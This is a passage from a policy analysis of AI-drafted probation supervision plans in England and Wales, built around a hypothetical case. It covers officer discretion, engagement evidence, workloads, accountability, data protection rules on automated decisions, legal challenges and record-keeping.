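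Stephanie Fleming and Janna Broaddus write about automated systems in the same issue. In "Alert Reviewed. No Action.", they argue that records should capture the reasoning behind a decision as well as its outcome. Suppose Daniel's tag sends an alert because he got home 40 minutes after his curfew. His officer rings him, hears that his bus broke down and confirms this with the bus company. If she records only that she reviewed the alert and took no action, and he later hurts someone, the entry will look like a missed warning. Adding a sentence to explain her decision would protect her and help the next officer understand the case.

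The same approach would suit draft plans, as long as officers write the reasons in their own words. A drop-down menu of acceptable reasons would be quicker, but officers would soon learn to pick the one that attracts the fewest questions.

Less discretion can also be an improvement. Natasha Du Rose, writing in the same issue, examines how someone's progress through prison, parole and probation can depend on individual decisions and opportunities, and calls for more consistency and transparency. Dyck and colleagues cite research in which risk assessment tools increased agreement between officers' plans. If one officer always remembers to offer a housing service and another always forgets, software that prompts both is fairer to the people they supervise. It makes sense for officers to be consistent about whether a plan addresses someone's drug use, but to have much more freedom in how it does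 so.

### The person's part in making the plan

People who help to make a plan may tell their officer more. Wong and Horan, in *Co-production and engagement through disagreement*, describe a trial of Enablers of Change, an alternative to OASys. The officer and the person on probation sat side by side at a computer and completed the assessment and plan together. People disclosed information that their officers hadn't known, and felt that the officers treated them with warmth and understanding. Officers and the people they supervised sometimes disagreed, especially about risk, but people became more engaged when officers handled the disagreement well.

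An AI draft could undermine joint planning if the officer arrives with a finished plan and asks for comments. Someone who has just left prison may not feel able to tell an officer that part of it is wrong. But the draft could also give them something specific to disagree with, which is often easier than answering an open question such as "What are your goals?" Nobody appears to have compared starting from a draft with starting from open questions in probation.

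Buckley (2023), in *The role of engagement for positive outcomes in probation*, examined inspectors' comments on 100 cases from 2022, half with sufficient early progress and half without. The findings support HMPPS's "do with" approach and work tailored to what matters to each person. But some inexperienced or unconfident officers made decisions that suited the person but made progress less likely, and some were so flexible about attendance that the work lost direction.

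Buckley also reviews older interviews with people on probation. In one study of 60 people, about two in three said an officer's ability to listen and show interest and understanding helped them talk. In other research, people felt "processed" or "managed" when officers were late, rushed or seemed not to care.

People interviewed for Nacro's *A Probation Service fit for the future*, the November 2026 briefing from its Better Futures Project, valued honesty, the ability to listen, empathy and a caring, non-judgemental attitude in officers. Nacro wants these qualities to guide officer recruitment and training. It also reports that the sharp rise in recalls has affected people's relationships with their officers. This is understandable, because the officer who asks how someone is doing can also start their recall to prison.

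If an officer reads a person's goals from a screen, in words the person has never used, the person is unlikely to believe that the officer listened. AI could still help when someone moves to a new officer. In research by the charity User Voice, which Buckley cites, more than 40% of people on probation had had at least two officers, and changes of officer damaged trust and forced people to repeat themselves. With an accurate AI summary, a new officer could spend the first meeting on what has changed since the person's previous meeting.

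### Supervision and reoffending

Moore and Burgoine provide the most relevant large set of figures for England and Wales. They linked inspectors' judgements from 2018 and 2019 to police records for 2,885 people. Where inspectors thought that the officer had delivered supervision effectively and engaged the person, 36% reoffended within a year. Where they didn't, 47% did. The table also shows how many people on community sentences completed them successfully:

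| Predicted likelihood of reoffending | Reoffended: engaged | Reoffended: not engaged | Completed sentence: engaged | Completed sentence: not engaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 17% | 24% | 88% | 70% |
| Medium | 39% | 44% | 68% | 52% |
| High or very high | 65% | 73% | 51% | 42% |

Within each risk group, reoffending differs by five to eight percentage points, less than the overall gap of 11. Part of the overall gap therefore arises because officers engaged lower-risk people more often. The link between engagement and reoffending remained statistically significant after Moore and Burgoine adjusted for age, gender, ethnicity, previous convictions and other factors.

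The officer may not account for all of the remaining difference. Someone who has already decided to stop offending is easier to engage, and inspectors might credit the officer for that person's cooperation. The inspectors also judged how officers delivered supervision, not who wrote the plan. The study supports protecting the relationship, but it doesn't show that AI drafting would harm it.

The finding on people's strengths bears more directly on what a planning system should write. The reoffending rate was 30% where officers built on someone's strengths or on helpful influences in their life, 40% where strengths existed but officers didn't build on them, and 63% where inspectors found no relevant strengths. The last group probably had much harder lives, so the fairer comparison is between the first two. A system that drafts from records full of failures would tend to miss these strengths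 and influences unless officers asked about them.

### Where the saved time would go

Ministers and developers argue that AI reduces paperwork and so gives officers more time with the people they supervise. The House of Lords Justice and Home Affairs Committee accepted a version of this argument, according to the Centre for Crime and Justice Studies' *Do We Want a High-Tech Future for the Probation Service?*. In that article, the criminologist Mike Nellis argues that the Ministry of Justice is using the staffing crisis to turn probation into an agency for punishment and surveillance.

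Nellis has some strong evidence about ministers' aims. Shabana Mahmood, a former justice secretary, said she wanted to use AI and other technology so that "the eyes of the state can be on you at all times", and the government plans a large expansion of electronic tagging. Nellis expects time-saving tools such as transcription to lead to AI agents that plan supervision, and doubts that a service used to constant innovation could decide to stop there. His prediction about policy is plausible, but a draft plan could include less surveillance as easily as more. The effect would depend on what officials set the software to prioritise and what officers did with the hours it saved.

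Officers might not spend those hours with the people they supervise. Suppose an officer works 1,600 hours a year, has 50 cases and saves two hours on one plan for each, or 100 hours in total. She could spend two more hours a year with each person, enough for four extra half-hour meetings. Or her manager could give her three more cases, since each now takes 30 hours instead of 32, and no one would get more time with her.

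An officer who saves time on paperwork might still have none to spare. The average workload for qualified officers was 118% of capacity between 2022 and 2024. If hers was the same, saving 100 hours would reduce it to about 112%. That would be a worthwhile improvement, but she still couldn't offer extra meetings without neglecting something else. Moore and Burgoine cite earlier inspection research in which the quality of supervision fell when officers found their workloads unmanageable, an effect noticeable at 50 or more cases. Larger caseloads could therefore cancel out the benefit of better paperwork.

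Policy may also direct the time elsewhere. The new seven-tier model sets a maximum level of supervision for each tier, and the government has announced a shift of staff time away from lower-risk people. That could be a sensible way to protect the public, but Nacro warns that lower-risk people may still have serious problems with mental health, drug use or housing, and could reoffend repeatedly without help. They could receive less staff time, even though ministers have promised more.

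The probation union Napo is in dispute over pay and workloads. Civil Service World's *Probation Service crisis is 'worse than prisons', union warns* (2026) reports that in August 2026 Napo's general secretary called on the new prime minister and justice secretary to recognise officers' importance to early release. By December, according to the Probation Institute, members had voted to strike and taken action short of a strike, but the union hadn't announced strike dates. Drafting software could ease the complaint about workloads, but only if managers don't fill the saved hours with new cases.

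Experts brought together by the government were more optimistic, but with conditions. The Government Office for Science's *Emerging technologies for offender rehabilitation* (2026) cites good evidence that apps, chatbots and similar tools can help with addictions or personal responsibility when they support relationships between staff and people on probation rather than replace them. The experts also advised governments to decide what they want to achieve before choosing a technology, and to get the support of the staff who will use it. Their notes came out in October 2026 but record a meeting in October 2024, before Justice Transcribe reached officers. They also mostly discussed tools that people on probation use themselves, so the evidence has little bearing on software that writes plans for officers.

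The Probation Service could settle much of this dispute with data it already collects, by comparing the number and length of meetings per person, caseloads and overtime before and after Justice Transcribe reached each office. If meetings became longer or more frequent while caseloads stayed the same, that would support the ministers' argument.

### Could drafts improve the weakest plans?

Many officers don't have time to write the thoughtful plans that critics of AI want to protect. In HMPPS's own audit, 38% of risk management plans failed, which leaves plenty of room for improvement.

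Pre-sentence reports have similar problems. Inspectors examined 490 of them from 2022 and 2023 and judged fewer than half sufficiently analytical and personalised, according to Revolving Doors' *Pre-sentence reports*. Only four in ten oral reports met the overall standard. Pre-sentence reports and supervision plans serve different purposes, but both require an officer to explain one person's behaviour and circumstances without using stock phrases.

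Some plans are much better than these figures suggest. When HM Inspectorate of Probation reviewed 292 cases in the North East in 2025, assessment and planning to reduce reoffending were among the strongest areas of work in most local units. In its September 2026 national findings, the inspectorate identified service delivery as the weakest part of public protection work, with delays in getting people onto programmes and too little work aimed at reducing harm. A better plan won't help someone who waits months for the programme it recommends. Late plans are a smaller problem than poor ones, as officers already finish 87% on time.

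A randomised trial could test whether AI drafts help where plans are worst. It would compare offices without drafts, offices with them, and offices where the officer and the person on probation agree the main goals before opening a draft. Experienced officers would rate the plans without knowing how colleagues had produced them. The average rating could obscure the most important result, which is how drafts change the shares of poor and excellent plans. If drafts cut the share of poor plans from 38% to 20% but also cut the share of excellent ones from 15% to 5%, the service would have to decide whether to accept that trade-off, and might use drafts only in offices with the weakest plans.

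The trial should also test how well officers know their cases. Two weeks after approving a plan, each officer could explain the case without the file, then say what she would change if, for example, the person lost their home. Researchers could ask the person on probation to name the plan's goals and say whether any were their own. After a year, officers in all three groups should write a few plans without AI, so researchers can see whether those who had relied on AI drafts have become worse at writing plans.

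## Who answers for a plan and how it can be challenged

Suppose Daniel's officer had been too busy to check his draft plan and had adopted it with all its faults: the reliance on Leanne, the missing police visit and the extra appointments caused by an old housing entry. In one version, Daniel seriously injures Leanne. In another, he hurts nobody, but the extra appointments clash with his shifts and he misses so many that the service recalls him to prison.

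McClory-Tiarks and colleagues worry that nobody would properly answer for harm like this, because developers, data providers, policymakers and front-line staff could each blame the others. But in England and Wales, the Probation Service is part of the Ministry of Justice, not a separate legal body. HMPPS's *Privacy notice* for an online probation service also names the ministry as the data controller, the body that decides why and how to use personal data. A claim about an officer's mistake, a manager's lack of oversight or the ministry's choice of software would therefore usually be against the ministry.

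| Party | What it controlled | What it owed | If Daniel injures Leanne | If Daniel is wrongly recalled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Officer | Whether to adopt, change or reject the draft | A proper assessment, with recorded reasons | Review of her decisions; possible discipline | Complaint; possible discipline |
| Manager | Allocation, workload, oversight of difficult cases | Oversight under HMPPS policy | The same review | Complaint; can stop a weak recall request |
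| Probation Service | Training, staffing, time for checks | Workable procedures and competent staff | Serious further offence review | Complaint, then the Prisons and Probation Ombudsman |
| Ministry | Choice and testing of software, score cut-offs, recall decisions | Data protection, equality and human rights duties | Human rights claim or, rarely, negligence | Representations, correction, judicial review, compensation |
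| Software supplier | Search method, model, updates | Its contract and its own data protection duties | Mainly a contract claim by the ministry | The same; compensation if it broke its own duties |
| Police and other agencies | Accuracy of what they sent | Checks before sending; notice of later corrections | Little, if they reported the visit accurately | Correction of any false fact they supplied |

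Investigators will probably look at the officer first, because she signed the plan. But the ministry approved the search threshold that excluded the police note and decided how much testing was enough, and her managers gave her the caseload. A fair inquiry would ask whether a competent officer with the same caseload could have caught the omission.

The supplier is further removed from Daniel and Leanne, who have no contract with it. When the ministry builds a tool itself, as it did with Justice Transcribe, there may be no outside supplier to blame. Buying the software wouldn't transfer the ministry's duties to the supplier. In October 2026 the data protection regulator gave companies a similar warning about AI that acts autonomously, Hodge (2026) reports in *Companies responsible for decisions made by 'autonomous' AI, says ICO*.

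### After a missed danger

When someone under supervision is charged with certain serious violent or sexual offences, HMPPS reviews how staff managed the case. HM Inspectorate of Probation also conducts these Serious Further Offence reviews. A review can establish what went wrong and recommend changes, but it doesn't award compensation.

Leanne could sue, though she might well lose. In *Michael v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2015), the Supreme Court confirmed that public bodies are not generally liable in negligence for failing to stop someone else from causing harm. One exception is when the public body made the danger worse. Leanne could argue that the plan did this by relying on her to help supervise a man who was a threat to her, but she would have to show that her role contributed to the attack.

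The Human Rights Act 1998 offers another route. Under a test from *Osman v United Kingdom* (1998), authorities must take reasonable steps if they know, or ought to know, of a real and immediate risk to an identifiable person's life. The ministry could hardly say it had no access to the police note, because the note was in its own case record. A search tool's failure to find the note is no better an excuse than an officer's failure to read it. But one police visit that ended in no further action probably wouldn't prove a real and immediate risk to life, so Leanne might get a full account of the failure but no legal remedy.

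### After a recall based on a false record

Daniel has more formal rights. Officials acting for the justice secretary decide whether to recall him. Under the Criminal Justice Act 2003, they must tell him the reasons after he returns to prison, and he can make written representations. In some cases the Parole Board then decides whether to release him.

These rights apply to the recall, which comes long after the false entry. The recall papers could accurately state that Daniel had missed appointments after several warnings, and they need not mention that his correct score of 23% would have meant fewer appointments. He would first have to find out about the housing entry, then show that it raised his score, that the score increased his supervision, and that the extra supervision led to the missed appointments.

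### Which data protection rules apply

Part 3 of the UK's *Data Protection Act 2018* sets separate data protection rules for law enforcement. They apply when a "competent authority" uses personal data for law enforcement purposes, which include carrying out criminal penalties. The Act's list, *Schedule 7 Competent authorities*, covers government departments such as the Ministry of Justice, outside providers of probation services, the Parole Board and those responsible for electronic monitoring.

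Drafting a supervision plan should therefore come under Part 3, not the UK General Data Protection Regulation (UK GDPR), which most organisations follow. McClory-Tiarks and colleagues refer to the UK GDPR when they discuss privacy in probation. The UK GDPR still covers related uses of data, such as a clinic's own treatment notes, but Daniel would normally rely on Part 3 to challenge his plan.

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Part 3's rules on automated decisions, with full effect from 5 February 2026. Previously, an authority could take a significant decision by solely automated means only if the law required or authorised it. Under the new rules, it can generally do so if it gives the person information about the decision, lets them make representations, provides human intervention on request, and lets them contest the result. A decision is significant if it has an adverse legal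 effect on the person or a similarly significant adverse effect.

A stricter rule covers decisions based even partly on sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnicity. An authority can't make these decisions by solely automated means unless the person has explicitly consented or the law requires or authorises the decision. Daniel's plan uses information about his drug treatment, so this rule would probably apply. Consent would be a weak basis, because someone who fears recall may not feel free to refuse.

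Authorities can be exempt from the four safeguards, for example to avoid obstructing an inquiry, according to the government's summary of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*. The statutory list also includes avoiding prejudice to the carrying out of criminal penalties. An authority that uses the exemption must have a human reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable. If the law allowed the automated decision, software could in principle tighten a restriction on Friday and an officer could review it on Monday.

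### When human involvement counts as meaningful

These safeguards apply only when there is "no meaningful human involvement" in the decision. If Daniel's officer is meaningfully involved, these provisions give him no right to the safeguards, even if software wrote the whole plan. He has that right if her involvement is a formality, but he has to find out that it was.

Part 3 doesn't specify how much checking is enough. It requires anyone applying the test to consider, among other things, how far profiling determined the decision. Profiling means using automated processing to evaluate someone, for example by predicting their behaviour. Ministers can make regulations, subject to Parliament's approval, that classify particular kinds of involvement as meaningful or not. They could use these to require real checks or to accept quite weak ones.

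The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the regulator, published draft guidance on automated decisions in March 2026. According to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision-making guidance* (2026), the ICO wants human involvement to be active rather than token. Reviewers should have the training to understand the system's logic, outputs, limits and risks. Designing the software doesn't count as human involvement, because designers work before there is a decision about anyone.

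This is sensible guidance, but the ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) covers only the UK GDPR and refers law enforcement bodies to a separate guide. That guide, *Right not to be subject to automated decision-making*, is under review and still describes the old rule. The ICO's July 2026 list of planned *Law enforcement* guidance included access requests but not automated decisions.

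Regulations that took effect on 12 May 2026 also require the ICO to produce a statutory code on AI and automated decisions, according to Burges Salmon's *Automated decision-making* (2026). On 13 November, in *AdTech 3.0* (2026), the ICO still described its guidance on these subjects as forthcoming. Probation therefore has a new legal test but no up-to-date guidance on how to meet it.

Evidence from recruitment suggests that organisations can easily misjudge how far people are involved in their decisions. The ICO spoke to more than 30 employers, many of whom said that their software only supported human decisions, but it often found no meaningful human involvement in practice. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) also reports inconsistent implementation. Supervising someone on licence is different from choosing job applicants, but busy probation officers have the same reason as busy recruiters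 to accept a ready-made answer.

A supervision plan contains several decisions, and an officer may be closely involved in some but not others. If Daniel's officer rewrote his goals but the software set his supervision level directly from the cut-off, that level could be a solely automated decision. If she approved the whole plan in two minutes, Daniel could argue that none of it had meaningful human involvement. The software might have logged how long she took, but the ministry would hold that log.

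### Finding out that AI was used

Daniel first needs to know that software drafted his plan. Under Part 3, the ministry must publish general information about why it uses personal data and what rights people have. In specific cases, it must also give people any further information they need to exercise those rights. This information could include the use of AI, but there is no express duty to label a plan as AI-generated once an officer has adopted it.

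HMPPS's privacy notice for its online "Check your probation account" service doesn't mention AI. The notice covers only that service, so people on probation may be told about AI elsewhere. It also shows how easily official explanations become outdated, because it lists Community Rehabilitation Companies among the bodies that may receive data, although these mostly private providers stopped supervising people in 2021.

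Daniel could ask his officer, but she may not know which notes in his record came from transcription software. A short statement on the plan would be more reliable. It could say that software produced the first draft, which kinds of records it used, who approved the plan and how to question it.

### Getting records and reasons

Under Part 3, Daniel can ask for a copy of his personal data and any available information about where the data came from. His request should cover any earlier drafts the ministry has kept, since they also contain information about him. The ministry only has to make a reasonable and proportionate search, so it would help him to ask specifically for the first draft, the sources and the inputs to his risk score.

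The ministry can withhold information to prevent crime or to protect other people. In Daniel's case it should probably withhold the record of the police visit, because disclosing it could put Leanne in danger. It may also withhold the fact that it has left something out if telling him would defeat the purpose of the restriction. Daniel can ask the ICO to check whether a restriction is lawful, but he may not know that one exists.

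Getting useful reasons is harder still. According to Slaughter and May's *New ICO guidance on ADM* (2026), the ICO's draft guidance calls for an explanation of the actual decision, including which aspects of the person's case influenced it. Repeating a general privacy notice would not be enough. This standard would suit supervision plans very well, but the draft applies it to automated decisions under the UK GDPR, not to an officer's decision under Part 3.

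Daniel might also receive his records too late to use them. The ministry normally has one month to answer a request and can take two more if the request is complex. Someone who wants a judge to review a decision must apply promptly, and within three months at most. If Daniel requested his records on the day of the disputed decision and the ministry used its full extension, he would receive them as his time to go to court ran out. Some recalls last only weeks, so he could also have finished the extra time in prison before he saw the housing entry.

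### Correcting a fact

Daniel has a strong case for correcting the housing entry, because he can produce a tenancy agreement. Under the Act, the ministry must correct inaccurate data without undue delay. It must also notify any competent authority that supplied the error and anyone who received it, and recipients must correct their own copies. If nobody can establish whether a disputed entry is accurate, the ministry must restrict its use. This restriction could keep an unsupported gang label out of the next draft plan.

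The right covers facts much better than opinions, because the Act defines "inaccurate" as incorrect or misleading as to a matter of fact. An entry such as "no stable housing" is easy to test, unlike "poorly motivated". If Daniel disputed being called poorly motivated, the ministry might only add his disagreement to the file. Part 3 also requires authorities to distinguish facts from personal assessments as far as possible. Software that rewrote a neighbour's suspicion as "current drug use" could put the ministry in breach of that duty.

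These correction rights don't cover some documents, including court decisions and documents created by or on behalf of a court in criminal proceedings. An error in a court order has to be raised with the court. Correcting a probation record doesn't automatically reopen decisions based on it, so Daniel should also ask the service to recalculate his score, reconsider his supervision level and tell whoever is reviewing his recall about the correction.

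Sobanan Narenthiran, the former prisoner who spoke to Statewatch, described a much less orderly process. He said staff often ignored or dismissed concerns about OASys entries unless the person had strong legal help, and that many people didn't know what an assessment said or had no real chance to respond before staff finalised it. His account can't show how often this happens, but errors would be easiest to correct at this stage, before they affect a score and a plan.

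### Complaints and judicial review

Since 19 June 2026, organisations have had to follow a new statutory process for data protection complaints, according to Travers Smith's *UK's data protection reforms take effect* (2026). Under the amended Part 3, reproduced in LexisNexis' *Rights under section 46 or 47*, an authority that refuses to correct someone's data must tell them about this right to complain. Daniel can also complain to the ICO, ask a court to order compliance or claim compensation for a breach.

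The ICO may be slow to help. In June 2026 campaigners threatened it with legal action, accusing it of ignoring thousands of complaints, according to Computer Weekly's *UK data regulator slammed over lack of action on complaints* (2026). People can take more general complaints about probation to the Prisons and Probation Ombudsman after the service has replied. The ombudsman can investigate and make recommendations, but can't order the service to change a plan.

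In a judicial review, a High Court judge decides whether a public body acted lawfully, fairly and rationally. The judge doesn't choose a better plan and usually sends an unlawful decision back for the public body to make again. For Daniel, the most useful precedent is *E v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2004). The Court of Appeal held that a mistake of fact can make a decision unlawful if it meets four conditions:

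- The mistake concerned an existing fact.
- The true position is uncontentious and objectively verifiable.
- The person affected, or their lawyer, didn't cause the mistake.
- The mistake played a material part in the reasoning.

The tenancy agreement would satisfy the second condition. The fourth is harder, because Daniel must show that the housing entry affected the decision. His case would be much stronger with a saved calculation that showed 33% with the entry and 23% without it.

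### Equality and human rights duties

Under the Human Rights Act, the ministry must respect people's private and family lives, and any interference must be lawful and proportionate. A curfew that stopped Daniel from seeing his daughter would need a good reason, and a suggestion from the software wouldn't be enough.

The Equality Act 2010 prohibits discrimination by public bodies. Its public sector equality duty also requires them to consider the effect of their policies on people with different characteristics, including race, sex and disability. In *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020), the Court of Appeal ruled that the police had breached this duty by using live facial recognition without taking reasonable steps to find out whether the software was biased. The supplier had kept its training data confidential for commercial reasons, but the court held that this didn't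 relieve the police of their duty.

The claimant in *Bridges* didn't have to prove that the software was biased. A challenge to a planning system could likewise focus on whether the ministry had tested it before use. This would particularly help people on probation, who can't run the tests themselves. A ruling against the ministry might lead to better testing without changing any individual's plan.

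### European standards

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation that includes the UK, adopted Recommendation CM/Rec(2024)5 on AI in prisons and probation in October 2024. Under the recommendation, governments should use AI lawfully and proportionately, be open about its use, and keep people in control of decisions that affect human rights. AI should assist staff without replacing them or their contact with the people they supervise. People should also be able to complain and have a human review decisions that affect their human rights.

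The recommendation is relevant because it covers tools that only assist staff. Governments are not legally bound to follow it, though, so Daniel's lawyer could cite it as evidence of good practice but couldn't sue the ministry just for ignoring it.

The European Union's AI Act is binding, though not in the UK. It classifies systems as high-risk if authorities use them to assess someone's risk of reoffending, and its definition of law enforcement includes carrying out criminal penalties. A planning system that scored Daniel would therefore probably be high-risk. A tool that only formatted an officer's own notes might be exempt because it performs a narrow procedural task, but not if it profiled people.

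Suppliers of high-risk systems must manage risks, document how the system works and design it so that people can oversee it. Organisations that use the systems must assign oversight to competent staff and keep any automatic logs they control for at least six months. A person significantly affected by a decision based on a system's output can ask for a clear explanation of the system's role in that decision. This right goes further than the UK safeguards because it can apply even when a human made the final decision.

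These rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In May 2026, negotiators for the EU's member states and Parliament agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for systems of this kind. The six-month minimum for keeping logs may also be too short for probation. If Daniel committed a serious offence ten months after his officer adopted the plan, the authority might already have deleted the logs showing how the software produced it.

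### Court cases and state law in North America

The best-known American case on risk scores is *State v. Loomis*, which the Wisconsin Supreme Court decided in 2016. Eric Loomis objected to a judge's use of the COMPAS risk score at his sentencing, partly because the supplier wouldn't reveal how it weighted the facts. The court allowed judges to consider the score but not to treat it as the deciding factor. It also required reports containing a score to warn judges that the method was secret and that studies had questioned its treatment of minorities.

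The court said judges should not use COMPAS to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, but it accepted the tool's use in setting conditions of supervision, so the judgment protects people on probation less than it may appear to. Loomis could check his answers and the public records about him, but not the formula. Someone in Daniel's position could find the housing error that way but could not calculate how much difference it made.

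In *Ewert v. Canada* (2018), Jeffrey Ewert, a Métis prisoner, argued that nobody had shown that five psychological and statistical risk tools were accurate for Indigenous people. The Supreme Court of Canada ruled that the prison service had breached its statutory duty to take all reasonable steps to ensure that the information it used was accurate. The service had known about the concerns for years and had kept using the tools without adequate research.

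Ewert won a declaration that the service had broken the law, but the court rejected his constitutional claims and didn't order his release. The decision isn't binding in England and Wales. But Part 3 also contains a duty of accuracy, so a lawyer there could use similar reasoning against a score the ministry had never tested on the relevant group.

American states have passed few rules specifically about AI in community supervision, but a Virginia law in force since July 2025 requires the person responsible for a decision about probation, parole or correctional supervision to make it, and requires a human to be involved. People can challenge an AI recommendation by any means the law already allows, which is useful but does little for someone who doesn't know there was a recommendation.

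### The documents a later inquiry would need

The final version of Daniel's plan alone wouldn't show an investigator whether the software or the officer wrote that Leanne was a source of support. It also wouldn't show whether the officer had seen the police note or the software had processed it.

| Document | What it would show |
|---|---|
| First draft and final plan | Which statements came from the software |
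| Officer's changes and reasons | What she considered and why she accepted it |
| Case record as it stood that day | What was available before later corrections |
| Searches, passages retrieved and near misses | Why the police note never reached the LLM |
| Score inputs, formula version and cut-off | How the housing entry changed his supervision |
| Model version, instructions and settings | Which system wrote the draft, and whether others have the same fault |
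| Access logs | Which notes the officer opened, and when |
| Manager's approval and caseload records | Who else saw the plan and how much time staff had |
| Test results available at the time | Whether the ministry already knew of the weakness |
| Correction requests and notices | Who knew that an entry was wrong |

The list of near misses, the passages that scored just below the threshold for being sent to the LLM, is the easiest part of the log to forget. If the log contained only the passages the LLM received, it would show six favourable notes about Leanne but not the police note, and the software would appear to have worked well.

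Part 3 already requires some of this evidence. Authorities must log when someone consults, changes, combines or discloses data in an automated system and, as far as possible, who consulted or disclosed the data. Authorities no longer have to log a justification for each consultation or disclosure, a change that Magrath's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* dates to 20 August 2025. The logs can therefore show that an officer opened a note, but not why she opened it or whether she understood it.

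Authorities must also take steps, based on an assessment of the risks, to make it possible to establish the precise details of any automated processing. This duty is a good legal basis for keeping the draft, its sources and the model version. Rerunning the model is a poor substitute, because it may produce a different draft and the supplier may have withdrawn the old version.

The Act permits use of the logs for checking that processing was lawful, for security, for criminal proceedings and for an authority's own monitoring, including staff discipline. It doesn't specifically mention civil claims, so lawyers might argue about whether Leanne could use the logs in one.

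Keeping every record forever would breach the duty to delete data that are no longer needed. A reasonable compromise would be to keep the first draft, final plan and processing records for the length of the sentence plus the usual period for complaints and claims, and for longer after a recall or serious offence. The probation service wouldn't need to save every keystroke. It should set how long to keep records before anyone uses the software, because a developer's default setting could otherwise delete records needed as evidence.

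### Public records and inspection

Individual challenges work best when outsiders can also examine the system. Part 3 requires an authority to carry out a data protection impact assessment before it starts processing that is likely to put people's rights at high risk. An AI planning system would almost certainly need one. The authority must describe the planned use, assess the risks and explain how it will reduce them. If the assessment showed a high risk without measures to reduce it, the ministry might have to consult the ICO before creating the new set of records.

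The government also has an Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, a template that departments use to publish how a tool works, what data it uses and who is responsible for it. The Ministry of Justice published a record for the search tool in nDelius, but its 2026 snapshot lists the records for Justice Transcribe, online check-ins, Fred and the pre-sentence report pilot as pending. A record published after national launch can still be useful, but it comes too late for the public to question a tool's design before staff depend on the tool.

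The gap is larger for general-purpose tools. The ministry says that Copilot Chat, the assistant available to all its staff, doesn't require a transparency record. That may be reasonable for tidying up an email. But if an officer pasted in case notes and asked for a plan, Copilot Chat would be serving as a planning system with no public record of that use. The ministry should either ban this use or subject it to the same tests and logs as a planning tool.

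HM Inspectorate of Probation provides independent scrutiny, but it is still learning how to inspect AI. Its digital strategy, published in September 2026, includes building the knowledge to inspect services shaped by data and generative AI. The inspectorate aims to complete the strategy's wider changes by 2030. In the meantime, inspectors could use their existing skills to read the case record, compare it with the first draft and final plan, and judge whether the officer noticed what was missing from the draft.

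### The proposed probation checklist

McClory-Tiarks and colleagues propose a responsible AI checklist for probation, based partly on one that police chiefs published in 2025. They argue that probation needs its own version because AI could affect someone's supervision, family life and rehabilitation over a long period. They also want it to take account of the Council of Europe recommendation. The checklist would have five functions:

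- a compulsory decision-making tool before the service adopts AI
- a governance document that staff keep up to date while the system is in use
- a professional safeguard for practitioners
- protection for the rights of people under supervision
- a way to learn from experience and adapt, evaluate or withdraw the system

The checklist is a good outline, but it is still a proposal, and the paper doesn't list the questions staff would have to answer. Publication would help, because a ministry that needs to save time has an interest in approving its own software. The checklist would also need named people with the power to refuse or suspend a system. Otherwise, the software could keep producing plans even after staff had recorded a serious problem.

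Daniel's case suggests that an ordinary approval form might not record who will look for other people affected by the same fault. If an investigator finds that the search tool misses notes about "the female occupant", the service would need to correct Daniel's plan, find every other plan drafted with that version of the tool, search the records again and give urgent cases to officers first. It should also check whether anyone has gone back to prison because of a plan with the same kind of error, and tell them in time to challenge the recall.
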